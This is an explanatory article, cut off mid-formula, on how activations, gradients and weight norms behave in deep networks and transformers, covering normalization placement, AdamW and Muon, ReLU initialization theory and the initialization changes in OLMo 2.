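# Signal propagation and weight norms in large neural networks during and after training

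## How signals and gradients pass through a deep network

A deep neural network is a long sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by a matrix of adjustable numbers called weights, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The layers' output vectors are called activations. Large language models are networks of this type. One of the biggest, the Chinese model Kimi K3, has a total of 2.8 trillion parameters (Shi, Wang and Li, 2026, *MeqMuon*), nearly all of them entries of weight matrices.

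Training sets the weights. The developer runs some text through the model and computes the loss, a single number that measures how badly the model predicted that text. The developer then computes the gradient, which lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. An optimizer moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats with new text.

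At each training step, activations travel forward through the network from the input to the loss, and gradients travel backward through the same weights from the loss to the input. Signal propagation is the study of how the size and direction of both change from layer to layer. A network learns only if both still have a usable size after crossing it.

### Backpropagation as a product

Write $h_l$ for the activations that enter layer $l$, so that the layer computes $h_{l+1} = f_l(h_l)$. The layer's Jacobian $J_l$ is the matrix of its derivatives: the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes as input $j$ changes. For a network of $N$ layers with loss $L$, the chain rule of calculus gives

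$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_0} = J_0^\top J_1^\top \cdots J_{N-1}^\top \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_N}.$$

Backpropagation evaluates this product from right to left, one Jacobian at a time, starting at the loss. In a plain ReLU layer, $h_{l+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_l h_l)$, the Jacobian is $W_l$ with zeros in the rows where ReLU outputs zero. The same matrix therefore scales both the activations in the forward pass and the gradients in the backward pass.

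The gradient for the entry of $W_l$ that connects input $j$ to output $i$ is the backward signal at output $i$ multiplied by the activation at input $j$. If either factor has shrunk to nearly zero, the weight barely changes.

Depth makes signal size hard to control because each layer rescales the signal and these factors multiply. If each layer enlarges the signal by 5%, it grows by a factor of $1.05^{100} \approx 131$ over 100 layers, while a 5% reduction per layer leaves about 0.6% of the original. No single factor fully describes a real layer, since its matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others. Initialization formulas set the scale of the random starting weights so that the average factor is close to one.

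### One transformer block

Language models use an arrangement of layers called the transformer. The model first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector of $d$ numbers for each. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the stream as a shared communication channel that every component reads from and adds its output to. After the last block, one more matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the model's prediction of the next token.

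A block adds to the stream twice. Attention comes first, and it moves information between positions in the text. Three matrices turn the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ into a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The model then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

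Here $d_k$ is the dimension of a query. The $s_{ij}$ are the attention logits, which the softmax on the right turns into positive weights that sum to one. Attention's output at position $i$ is the weighted average of the values $v_j$, multiplied by an output matrix $W_O$. A real block runs many such units, called heads, in parallel. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes each head as reading from the streams at earlier positions and writing to the current one.

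The softmax saturates when one logit is much larger than the rest, which matters a great deal later in training. Suppose only two positions compete. If their logits differ by 1, the position with the larger logit gets 73% of the attention, and its share changes at a rate of about 0.2 per unit change in the gap. If the logits differ by 10, it gets 99.995%, and the rate falls to about 0.00005. Because the output then hardly responds to the input, almost no gradient passes back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

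The second addition comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Its basic form has two matrices with a nonlinearity between them, $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x)$. Models that follow the design of Meta's Llama family add a third matrix that acts as a gate.

The remaining part is normalization. LayerNorm takes a vector $v$, subtracts the mean $\mu$ of its entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned gain $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ to each entry:

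$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v) = \gamma \odot \frac{v - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. RMSNorm, the simpler version in many recent models, skips the mean and the shift and divides by the root mean square of the entries. With all gains at one, RMSNorm maps the vector (3, 4) to about (0.85, 1.13). It maps (300, 400) to exactly the same place. Whatever size the incoming vector had is gone, and the gains alone decide the size of what comes out.

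### Where the normalization goes

The original transformer of 2017 normalized the stream itself, after each addition. This is post-norm. Most developers have since switched to pre-norm, which normalizes only the copy of the stream that a component reads. With $F_l$ for either attention or the MLP and $\mathrm{LN}$ for the normalization layer, the two designs are

$$\text{post-norm: } x_{l+1} = \mathrm{LN}\big(x_l + F_l(x_l)\big), \qquad \text{pre-norm: } x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l\big(\mathrm{LN}(x_l)\big).$$

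The difference changes each layer's Jacobian. In pre-norm, the Jacobian has the form $I + A_l$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $A_l$ is the Jacobian of the whole branch. The product for two layers is $I + A_1 + A_2 + A_2 A_1$, and the expansion contains a bare $I$ for any number of layers. This term represents a path along which the gradient travels from the top of the network to the bottom unchanged. In post-norm, every term includes the Jacobian of every normalization layer on the way, so no such path exists. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) proves both statements, but cautions that the identity term does not guarantee a lower bound on the total gradient, because the other terms can in principle cancel or outweigh it. Popular explanations tend to omit this caveat.

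*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) provided the practical evidence by deriving gradient sizes at initialization for a simplified transformer and measuring them in real ones. The size of LayerNorm's Jacobian is inversely proportional to the length of its input. In post-norm, that length is the same at every depth. In pre-norm, each addition lengthens the residual stream, whose expected squared length grows linearly with depth, so the final normalization layer scales the gradients down by roughly the square root of the number of layers. The measurements agreed with this analysis: as the encoder and decoder were each deepened from 6 to 14 layers, the gradient of the last MLP matrix stayed near 1.6 in post-norm but fell in pre-norm. Within a single model, gradients were largest near the output in post-norm and about level across layers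 in pre-norm.

Large gradients near the output can destabilize the first steps of training, so developers of post-norm models use warm-up, which starts the learning rate near zero and raises it over several thousand steps. Xiong and colleagues' post-norm translation model scored 8.45 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, without warm-up and about 34 with it. The pre-norm model scored about 34 without warm-up.

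A more recent comparison, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), supports this. It trained models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters under hundreds of random hyperparameter settings and found post-norm harder to tune at all three sizes. These models are tiny, though, and the result is more about how easy it is to find good settings than how good the best settings are.

Pre-norm never resets the residual stream, so the stream keeps growing while each block still reads an input of fixed size. *SiameseNorm* (2026) argues that deep blocks therefore contribute less and less relative to the stream, and *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) makes the same point in arguing for a return to post-norm. Most current decoders, the transformers that generate text, still use pre-norm, according to *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026).

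### The size of a weight matrix

"How big are the weights?" has more than one answer. The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$A$ and $B$ differ only in the sign of one entry, so they have the same Frobenius norm, $\sqrt{4+1+1+4} = \sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$, but their spectral norms differ. $A$ sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), stretching it by a factor of 3, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, a factor of 1. These two factors are the singular values of $A$, and the larger is its spectral norm. $B$ rotates every vector and stretches it by a factor of $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, so its spectral norm is 2.24.

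For an input that points in a random direction, the average squared stretch is the squared Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F^2$ divided by the number of input dimensions, here $10/2 = 5$ for both matrices. The Frobenius norm therefore suits random starting weights, which have no relation to their inputs. Training creates such a relation, and activations that line up with a matrix's strongest direction grow faster than its Frobenius norm would suggest. From here on, "weight norm" means the Frobenius norm unless the text specifies the spectral norm.

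### The optimizer step

The standard optimizer for language models has been AdamW. At step $t$ it takes the gradient $g_t$ and updates two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,(g_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,(g_t^2 - v_{t-1}).$$

Each average thus moves a fixed fraction of the way toward the newest value.

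Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so AdamW divides them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ to get corrected values $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$. The weights $\theta$ then move:

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta_t \;-\; \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ sets the strength of weight decay, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The averages typically use $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$.

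The fraction on the right divides the gradient by its own recent size. On the first step it equals plus or minus one for every weight, whether the gradient was a thousand or a thousandth. On later steps it is usually not exactly plus or minus one, but the size of an AdamW update still depends mostly on $\eta$ and very little on the overall scale of the gradients.

The first term is the weight decay, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) moved outside the fraction in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*. Until then, software libraries had added a penalty on squared weights to the loss. The resulting shrinkage was divided along with the gradient, so weights with large gradients shrank less than the rest. Decoupled decay shrinks all weights by the same fraction, which is 0.003% per step with $\eta = 0.0003$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. This shrinkage accumulates over a long run, and it and the growth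 from the updates tend toward a balance, the equilibrium norm. The formula above follows the PyTorch library, which multiplies weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, whereas the original paper multiplies them by $1-\lambda$. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) discuss this difference at length in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*.

Muon, a newer optimizer, updates each hidden weight matrix as a whole. According to OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.optim.muon*, it replaces the running sum of gradients with the nearest orthogonal matrix, which makes all the nonzero singular values of the update roughly equal. AdamW still updates the embeddings, the output matrix and the gains. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) added weight decay to Muon and adjusted the update size for each matrix. The developers of DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3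 all used Muon for pretraining.

### Scale-invariant weights

Normalization discards a vector's size, so if a normalization layer directly follows a matrix $W$, doubling $W$ doubles the layer's input but leaves its output and the loss unchanged. Such weights are scale-invariant, meaning that $L(cW) = L(W)$ for every $c > 0$.

Differentiate both sides of that equation with respect to $W$. The right side gives $\nabla L(W)$. On the left the chain rule brings out a factor of $c$, giving $c\,\nabla L(cW)$. Therefore

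$$\nabla L(cW) = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla L(W).$$

When a layer's output is normalized, multiplying its weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged and divides their gradients by ten. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) works out how this affects learning speed, which depends on the relative update, the size of a step divided by the size of the weights. Suppose plain gradient descent changes a matrix by 1% per step. If the weights double, the step halves, so the relative update drops to 0.25%. Under Adam-type optimizers the step keeps its size, so the relative update drops to 0.5%. In both cases larger weights slow learning, and weight decay speeds it up by keeping the norm down. Weight decay cannot make the model simpler here, because the function does not depend on the size of the weights.

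Differentiating with respect to $c$ instead, and then setting $c = 1$, shows that the gradient is perpendicular to $W$. Arora, Li and Lyu (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization*, concluded that without weight decay, the norm of scale-invariant weights rises at every step of gradient descent, because a step perpendicular to $W$ always lands farther from the origin. This growth automatically lowers the effective learning rate.

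The 1/c rule applies to the gradient that $W$ receives. The gradient that passes *through* $W$ to earlier layers does not change, because the larger matrix and the smaller Jacobian of the normalization layer cancel. Larger weights increase the signal in a plain network, but they slow learning when a normalization layer follows them.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that this describes an actual language model only approximately. A pre-norm block normalizes before its matrices rather than after them. Doubling $W_Q$ therefore doubles the attention logits, unless the model also normalizes its queries, and doubling an MLP's output matrix doubles what that block adds to the residual stream. A looser symmetry holds exactly: multiplying a matrix by $c$ and dividing the gains of the normalization layer in front of it by $c$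 leaves the model's output unchanged. Under either symmetry, the norm of a matrix on its own is a poor guide to how strongly the layer acts.

Developers use the backward pass both to train a model and to inspect it. In pretraining and fine-tuning, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and an optimizer uses it to update the weights. In attribution, they keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient of an output, such as the logit of one word, with respect to the input tokens or internal activations, to see which of them the output depends on. Both calculations use the same Jacobians, so a saturated softmax that keeps a query matrix from learning can also make a token look irrelevant when the answer depends on it.

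## What variance-preserving initialization guarantees in a plain ReLU network

A plain ReLU network has no normalization layers or residual stream, so only its weight matrices control the size of the signal. These matrices start as random numbers, and the developer mainly chooses their variance. The two standard rules for choosing it date from 2010 and 2015, when researchers were struggling to train image classifiers with five to thirty layers. Hardly anyone trains plain networks at scale now, but deep learning libraries still include these rules, and later theory starts from them.

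### Deriving the rules

Consider one output of a layer before the ReLU, $y = \sum_j w_j x_j$. The number of inputs, $n_{\text{in}}$, is the layer's fan-in. Draw the weights independently with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The average squared output is then

$$\mathbb{E}[y^2] = \sum_{j,k} \mathbb{E}[w_j w_k]\,\mathbb{E}[x_j x_k] = n_{\text{in}}\,\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[x^2].$$

The first equality splits the average of a product into a product of averages, which requires the weights to be independent of the inputs. The second holds because the product of two different weights averages to zero, so only the terms with $j = k$ remain.

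If the layer is linear, the signal keeps its size when $n_{\text{in}}\sigma^2 = 1$. The backward pass gives a similar condition. The gradient at one input is a sum over all the outputs that the input feeds, of which there are $n_{\text{out}}$ (the fan-out), so gradients keep their size when $n_{\text{out}}\sigma^2 = 1$. No single variance satisfies both conditions unless the layer has as many outputs as inputs. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, settled on a compromise between them:

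$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2}{n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}}.$$

The usual recipe at the time drew weights uniformly between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$, which gives a variance of $1/(3n)$ and cuts the signal's mean square to a third at every linear layer. Glorot and Bengio compared this recipe with their own initialization in networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 units and the S-shaped activation function tanh. Their initialization reduced test error from 27.15% to 15.60% on an artificial shape-recognition task, but only from 1.76% to 1.64% on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits.

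Their derivation treats the activation function as linear. This is reasonable for tanh near zero but wrong for ReLU, and He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, corrected it. With weights drawn symmetrically around zero, $y$ is as likely to be negative as positive. ReLU therefore discards half of the mean square on average, and the recursion from one layer to the next becomes

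$$\mathbb{E}[y_{l+1}^2] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,n_{\text{in}}\,\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[y_l^2].$$

Setting the factor to one gives He's rule, $\sigma^2 = 2/n_{\text{in}}$. In the backward pass, the slope of ReLU is zero or one with equal probability, which also halves the expected squared gradient, so keeping the gradient variance constant across layers requires $\sigma^2 = 2/n_{\text{out}}$.

Suppose a ReLU layer has 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs. The forward rule sets the weight variance to 0.002, which quadruples the mean squared gradient as it passes back through the layer. The backward rule sets it to 0.0005, which reduces the mean squared forward signal to a quarter. Glorot's compromise, doubled for ReLU, gives 0.0008, which multiplies the mean squared forward signal by 0.4 and the mean squared gradient by 1.6.

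The conflict matters much less across a whole network than in a single layer, because the width ratios cancel in the product over all layers, leaving only the ratio of the first width to the last. For example, if the next layer goes from 4,000 units back to 1,000, the forward rule shrinks the gradient there by a factor of four and undoes the earlier growth. He and colleagues concluded that a developer can use either rule alone, and all their models converged with either.

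### Which networks trained

For layers of equal width $n$, Glorot initialization uses a weight variance of $1/n$, half of He's. In a ReLU network, this halves the mean square at every layer, so after thirty layers it is $2^{-30}$, or about one billionth, of its original value.

This loss slows every layer equally, because a weight's gradient is the product of a forward and a backward signal. In an early layer, the activations are strong, but the mean square of the backward signal has been halved nearly thirty times. In a late layer, the backward signal is strong and the activations have shrunk instead. The mean square of the product is therefore about a billionth of what it should be in every layer, which makes a typical weight gradient about 33,000 times too small. He and colleagues trained with gradient descent with momentum, whose steps are proportional to the gradient. An Adam-type optimizer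 would have restored most of the step size.

Their models were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image. The task was to sort photographs from the ImageNet dataset into 1,000 classes. The percentages below are the share of images for which the model's top-ranked class was wrong.

| Layers | Glorot's rule | He's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 33.90% | 33.82% |
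| 22 | converges | converges, and error starts falling earlier |
| 30 | stalls, with vanishing gradients | 38.56% |

At 14 layers, the choice of initialization makes no visible difference. At 22 layers, the mean square under Glorot's rule has fallen to about a four-millionth, but the network still trains, so training can tolerate a large loss of variance. At 30 layers, the choice determines whether the network trains at all, but the 30-layer network that did train was clearly worse than the 14-layer one. He et al. acknowledged that they had made deeper networks trainable without finding a benefit from the extra depth.

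He and colleagues' more practical aim was to replace the habit of giving all weights a standard deviation of 0.01 regardless of width. They calculated that, in a well-known network with ten convolutional layers, this makes the gradient at the second layer 17,000 times smaller than it would be under their rule. The network's designers had worked around the problem by training a shallower network first and using its weights to initialize the deeper ones.

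### The average network and the typical one

He's rule keeps the signal's mean square constant on average over random initializations, but not necessarily in the one network that the developer trains. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) illustrates the difference with a signal whose square each layer multiplies by either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. The average square over all networks stays constant. But most networks get about equal numbers of the two factors, and since 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, the square in a typical network shrinks by 1% every two layers. A few networks with unusually many factors of 1.1 keep the average up.

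For a ReLU network the size of this effect takes only a few lines to work out. Let $M_l$ be the mean square of the activations in layer $l$ of one particular network. Under He's rule with Gaussian weights and no biases (constants added to each output), every output of the next layer before its ReLU is Gaussian with variance $2M_l$. After the ReLU, its square has mean $M_l$ and variance $5M_l^2$. Averaging over the $n$ units of the layer divides that variance by $n$, so

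$$\frac{M_{l+1}}{M_l} \;\text{ has mean } 1 \text{ and variance } \frac{5}{n}.$$

The factors of successive layers multiply, so after $d$ layers the average of $M_d^2$ has grown by a factor of $\prod_l (1 + 5/n_l)$, which is close to $\exp(5\sum_l 1/n_l)$. The average of $\log M_d$ falls by about $5/(2n)$ per layer of width $n$, and the typical network's signal shrinks at this rate.

Hanin and Rolnick (2018) proved in *How to Start Training* that, in general, the fluctuations grow exponentially with the sum of the reciprocals of the layer widths. They tested this by training five designs on MNIST and counting how many passes over the data each needed to reach 20% accuracy. One design alternated layers of 30 and 10 units, another put all the 30-unit layers first, a third put them last, and a fourth used 15 units throughout. These four have the same sum at any given depth, because 1/30 + 1/10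 = 1/15 + 1/15, and they started to learn at similar speeds. The fifth, with 20 units throughout, has a smaller sum and was faster at every depth.

Small errors in the variance are more dangerous than these fluctuations. Hanin and Rolnick noticed that in 2018 the Keras library drew the weights for He initialization from a normal distribution truncated at two standard deviations. Truncation lowers the variance by about 23%, so after 100 layers the mean square is $0.77^{100}$ of its original value, which is less than a hundred-billionth.

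The effect of the fluctuations depends on the ratio of depth to width. In a network 64 units wide and 96 layers deep, the typical mean square ends at about 2% of its starting value. At the same depth but with 4,096 units per layer, a more usual width for a language model, it ends at 94%. In *Optimal Initialization in Depth*, Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle (2026) studied networks with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero. With two units per layer and a slope of 0.1, He's rule makes the activation vector shrink, over many layers, to about 44% of its previous length per layer, even though its average squared length never changes. They also proved that this shrinkage disappears as the width grows, which in effect justifies He's rule for wide networks.

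In *The Vanishing Empirical Variance in Randomly Initialized Deep ReLU Networks*, Grzejdziak-Zdziarski, Tax and Loog (2026) proved that under He initialization the kurtosis of the outputs grows without limit as depth increases, provided the widths stay below a fixed bound. For a quantity with mean zero, kurtosis is the average fourth power divided by the squared variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian and higher when rare, extreme values account for much of the variance. If nearly all the variance comes from rare cases, a finite sample will probably contain none of them, so the measured variance goes to zero with depth while the theoretical variance stays constant.

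The growth of kurtosis is closely related to Hanin and Rolnick's fluctuations. With Gaussian weights, the kurtosis is three times the average of $M^2$ divided by the square of the average of $M$, so it too grows by a factor of $1 + 5/n$ per layer. With 10 units per layer, this factor is 1.5, and 100 layers multiply the kurtosis by more than $10^{17}$. With 4,096 units, 100 layers raise it from 3 to about 3.4. The theorem holds at any fixed width, but its effect is slight at the depth-to-width ratios of current models.

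Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and colleagues drew 10,000 networks, each 10 units wide, for each of several random initialization methods. With He's rule, at least 90% of the networks had an output variance below 0.001 after 80 layers, measured across the full CIFAR-10 training set (small color photographs in ten classes). In training tests with 200 units per layer and up to 500 layers, all the random methods eventually failed, but a deterministic method that starts most layers as the identity matrix kept working.

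They also conjecture that skip connections, the additions that form a residual stream, cannot stop the growth of kurtosis. Hanin and Rolnick's results contradict this for at least one kind of residual network, which multiplies each layer's contribution by a scale and keeps the sum of the scales bounded however many layers there are. In such a network, every moment of the squared signal stays bounded, and so does the kurtosis. The conjecture may still hold for residual networks whose contributions do not shrink in this way.

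### Different inputs, same output

The mean square can stay constant while information about the input is lost, even in an infinitely wide network, where the fluctuations vanish. Suppose a unit's value is close to 5 in one random network and close to −5 in another, whatever the input image. Its variance over networks and images is about 25, but within either network its value carries almost no information about the image.

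Luther and Seung (2019), in *Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks*, split the total variance into the variance over inputs within a fixed network and the squared mean over inputs, both averaged over networks. He initialization preserves the sum, but the second part's share grows with each layer. Multiplying by random weights doesn't change the balance between them on average, but ReLU raises the mean of the values passing through it and lowers their variance.

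The cosine similarity between the activation vectors of two unrelated inputs shows how quickly this happens. It is 0 for vectors at right angles and 1 for vectors that point the same way. In a very wide network under He's rule, one layer takes it from $c$ to

$$K(c) = \frac{\sqrt{1-c^2} + c\,(\pi - \arccos c)}{\pi}.$$

If two inputs start with a cosine similarity of 0, it rises to 0.32 after one layer, 0.60 after three, 0.87 after ten and 0.99 after fifty. At fifty layers, only about 1% of the variance reflects which input the network received. The similarity converges to 1 more slowly than exponentially, so a twenty-layer network still separates its inputs fairly well.

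A deep ReLU network of this kind cannot keep its inputs apart without its gradients growing as they pass back through the layers. To correct this loss, a developer can set the biases so that every unit has mean zero over the inputs, then rescale the weights to restore the variance. Batch normalization, which standardizes each unit over a batch of training examples, has the same effect. In a wide network, the rescaling multiplies the signal by 1.21 at each layer, and the gradients grow by the same factor on the way back. Over 50 layers, they grow almost 14,000-fold. Luther and Seung measured nearly this growth rate in random networks 3,000 units wide.

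Luther and Seung tested which of the two matters more for training on two convolutional networks, one that classifies photographs and one that outlines neurons in microscope images. Preserving the variance over inputs made both networks train faster, with either of two optimizers. However, the networks were only about ten and twenty-three layers deep, and gradient growth of 21% per layer is still manageable at that depth.

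### The edge of chaos

A theory from 2016 puts both problems in one picture. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, extended earlier work by Poole and colleagues on random networks with very wide layers. Write the variance of the weights as $\sigma_w^2/n$, and let $\phi'$ be the slope of the activation function at a typical input $z$. When two nearly identical inputs pass through a layer, the squared distance between them changes by the factor

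$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(z)^2\big],$$

and in layers of equal width the mean squared gradient changes by the same factor on its way back.

If $\chi$ is below one, the network is in the ordered phase, where all inputs end up alike and gradients vanish. The network is in the chaotic phase if $\chi$ is above one, and similar inputs then drift apart until they are unrelated, while gradients explode. The boundary, $\chi = 1$, is called the edge of chaos. ReLU's slope is zero half the time and one otherwise, so $\chi = \sigma_w^2/2$ and the edge lies at $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, which is He's rule.

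The theory also predicts how deep a network can be and still train when its weight variance is slightly off the critical value. In the ordered phase, differences between inputs fade over a characteristic depth of $1/|\ln\chi|$ layers, which is about 20 for $\chi = 0.95$. Schoenholz and colleagues trained tanh networks of many depths and variances and found that they learned only if they were not much deeper than this. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, repeated the test on convolutional networks of 10 to 600 layers and found that the limit was about six times the characteristic depth. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, removes the critical point between order and chaos, so a network with dropout has a maximum trainable depth at any variance.

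A ReLU network is at the edge of chaos only when $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and there are no biases, and unrelated inputs still converge there, as in Luther and Seung's calculation. A tanh network has a line of such points, one for each bias variance. Toward one end of the line, the signals are small, tanh is almost linear, and inputs hardly converge.

Caesar used this freedom in training runs that help separate the effect of the shrinking signal from that of converging inputs. The networks were 64 units wide, had no normalization or skip connections, and trained for two passes over MNIST. At 96 layers, ReLU networks with He's rule reached 49% accuracy on average. Raising the variance slightly, to preserve the size of the typical signal rather than the average one, left accuracy about the same, at 48%. Caesar then used a leaky ReLU with a slope chosen for the depth, so that inputs converge only by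 a set amount. Those networks reached 92.5%, excluding 21 of the 100 that diverged. At a third of the learning rate, all 100 trained and reached 91%. This suggests that converging inputs hurt accuracy more than the shrinking signal did. However, the leaky ReLU method also changes the scale of the first layer, and Caesar attributes part of the improvement in related runs to that change.

### Dynamical isometry and the 10,000-layer network

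The factor $\chi$ is the mean squared singular value of a layer's Jacobian, so it averages over directions. A layer with $\chi = 1$ can still strongly stretch some directions and strongly shrink others. Suppose a layer has two directions, and it stretches one by a factor of 1.3 and shrinks the other to 0.56 of its length. The mean square is about one. If fifty such layers are stacked with these directions aligned, the first direction grows by a factor of about 500,000 and the second shrinks almost to zero.

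Dynamical isometry is the stricter condition that all singular values of the whole network's Jacobian are close to one. A deep network with Gaussian weight matrices cannot meet it, because the singular values of each matrix are widely spread. Orthogonal matrices preserve the length of every vector, so a network that uses them can meet the condition if the slope of its activation function is also near one almost everywhere, as with tanh for small signals. A ReLU network cannot, because the slope is zero for about half the units at every layer, whatever the weights are.

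Xiao and colleagues produced the strongest evidence of what initialization alone can do by training tanh convolutional networks of up to 10,000 layers without normalization or skip connections. Even with orthogonal weights, ordinary convolution filters blend neighboring positions, so only spatially uniform patterns survive thousands of layers. To prevent this, the researchers set each filter to zero except at its center, where they placed an orthogonal matrix. At the start of training, every layer then handles each position separately and no pattern fades.

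The 10,000-layer network reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10, and it needed about as many passes over the data as a network of 1,250 layers. A separate comparison isolates the effect of orthogonality by training two 4,000-layer networks, one with Gaussian and one with orthogonal initial weights, at the same weight variance, tuned to the edge of chaos. The orthogonal network had reached 95% on MNIST after 10,000 steps, while the Gaussian one was still below 60% after 90,000.

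But a 50-layer network from the same experiments scored 89.9% on CIFAR-10. It kept the images at full resolution, which was impractical for the deeper networks, so the comparison with 82% is not a fair test of depth. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless reported that test accuracy stopped improving somewhere between tens and hundreds of layers. They suggested that residual connections and batch normalization improve models as well as making deep ones trainable. Most of the field had adopted both by 2018, and in transformers the initial weight scale works together with them.

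### The assumption that training breaks

All of these results describe a network before its first update. The first step of the derivation requires the weights to be independent of the inputs, and the first update breaks that independence. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the activation it multiplies, so an update on one example adds a multiple of the layer's input vector to each row of the weight matrix.

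Small weight changes can shift a unit's output substantially if they align with its inputs. In a unit with 1,000 inputs, each equal to plus or minus one, and weights drawn by He's rule, the weights have a standard deviation of 0.045 and the output has a standard deviation of 1.4. Suppose every weight then changes by 0.001, about 2% of its typical size. If the signs of the changes are random, the changes mostly cancel and the output moves by about 0.03. If each change has the same sign as its input, the changes add up and the output moves by 1. The variance of the weights rises by 0.05% in either case, so a calculation based on variance cannot distinguish them.

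Glorot and Bengio noted in 2010 that simple variance calculations no longer apply during learning because the weights have come to depend on the activations. In their experiments with the older initialization, gradients at first shrank as they propagated back toward the input, as the theory predicts, but this trend reversed very quickly once training began. The weight gradients started out roughly the same size in every layer and then came to differ, with the largest in the layers nearest the input.

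## How OLMo 2 was initialized to keep activations and gradients level

OLMo is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes the models' training data, code and logs along with their weights. Readers can therefore see why a large model's initialization was changed and what the measured effect was.

OLMo-0424, the generation before OLMo 2, had two problems in training. First, the loss sometimes spiked, and the gradient norm (the length of the gradient over all weights) spiked more often, usually just before the loss did. Second, the gradient norm rose slowly during the run, and the spikes became more frequent as it rose. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, report that larger models spiked more often and that the two problems together would eventually make training diverge. They changed about ten things in response, including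 the initialization.

### From a depth-dependent rule to a single number

OLMo-0424 drew its starting weights with a standard deviation that depended on the width $d$ of the residual stream and, for some matrices, on the layer number $l$. Matrices that read from the stream used $1/\sqrt{d}$, and matrices that write to it used $1/\sqrt{2dl}$. OLMo 2 uses 0.02 everywhere. For a 7-billion-parameter model, with a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the standard deviations are:

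| Matrix | OLMo-0424 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads from the stream, any layer | 0.0156 | 0.02 |
| Writes to the stream, layer 1 | 0.0110 | 0.02 |
| Writes to the stream, layer 32 | 0.0020 | 0.02 |

The rules set nearly the same initial scale for the matrices that take input from the residual stream. They differ mainly in the output matrices of the late layers, whose initial weights are about ten times larger in OLMo 2.

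A fixed number for every width is what He and colleagues wanted to get rid of in 2015. With a standard deviation of 0.02, a matrix multiplies the mean square of its input by 0.0004 times its fan-in. That is 1.64 for a fan-in of 4,096 and 4.4 for the MLP's output matrix, which has 11,008 inputs. In a plain network these factors would compound from layer to layer. They cannot in OLMo 2, because it normalizes what each block adds to the stream:

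$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(F_l(x_l)\big).$$

Every addition therefore starts with a root mean square of about one, whatever the scale of the weights.

### The growth exponent

To compare the two rules, Walsh and colleagues initialized models at random and ran 50 documents through each. They recorded the activations at the first and last layers, and the gradients of the loss with respect to those activations. Averaging over documents and positions gave one vector $v$ for the first layer and one vector $v'$ for the last. The growth exponent is

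$$\lambda = \frac{1}{N}\,\ln\frac{\|v'\|}{\|v\|},$$

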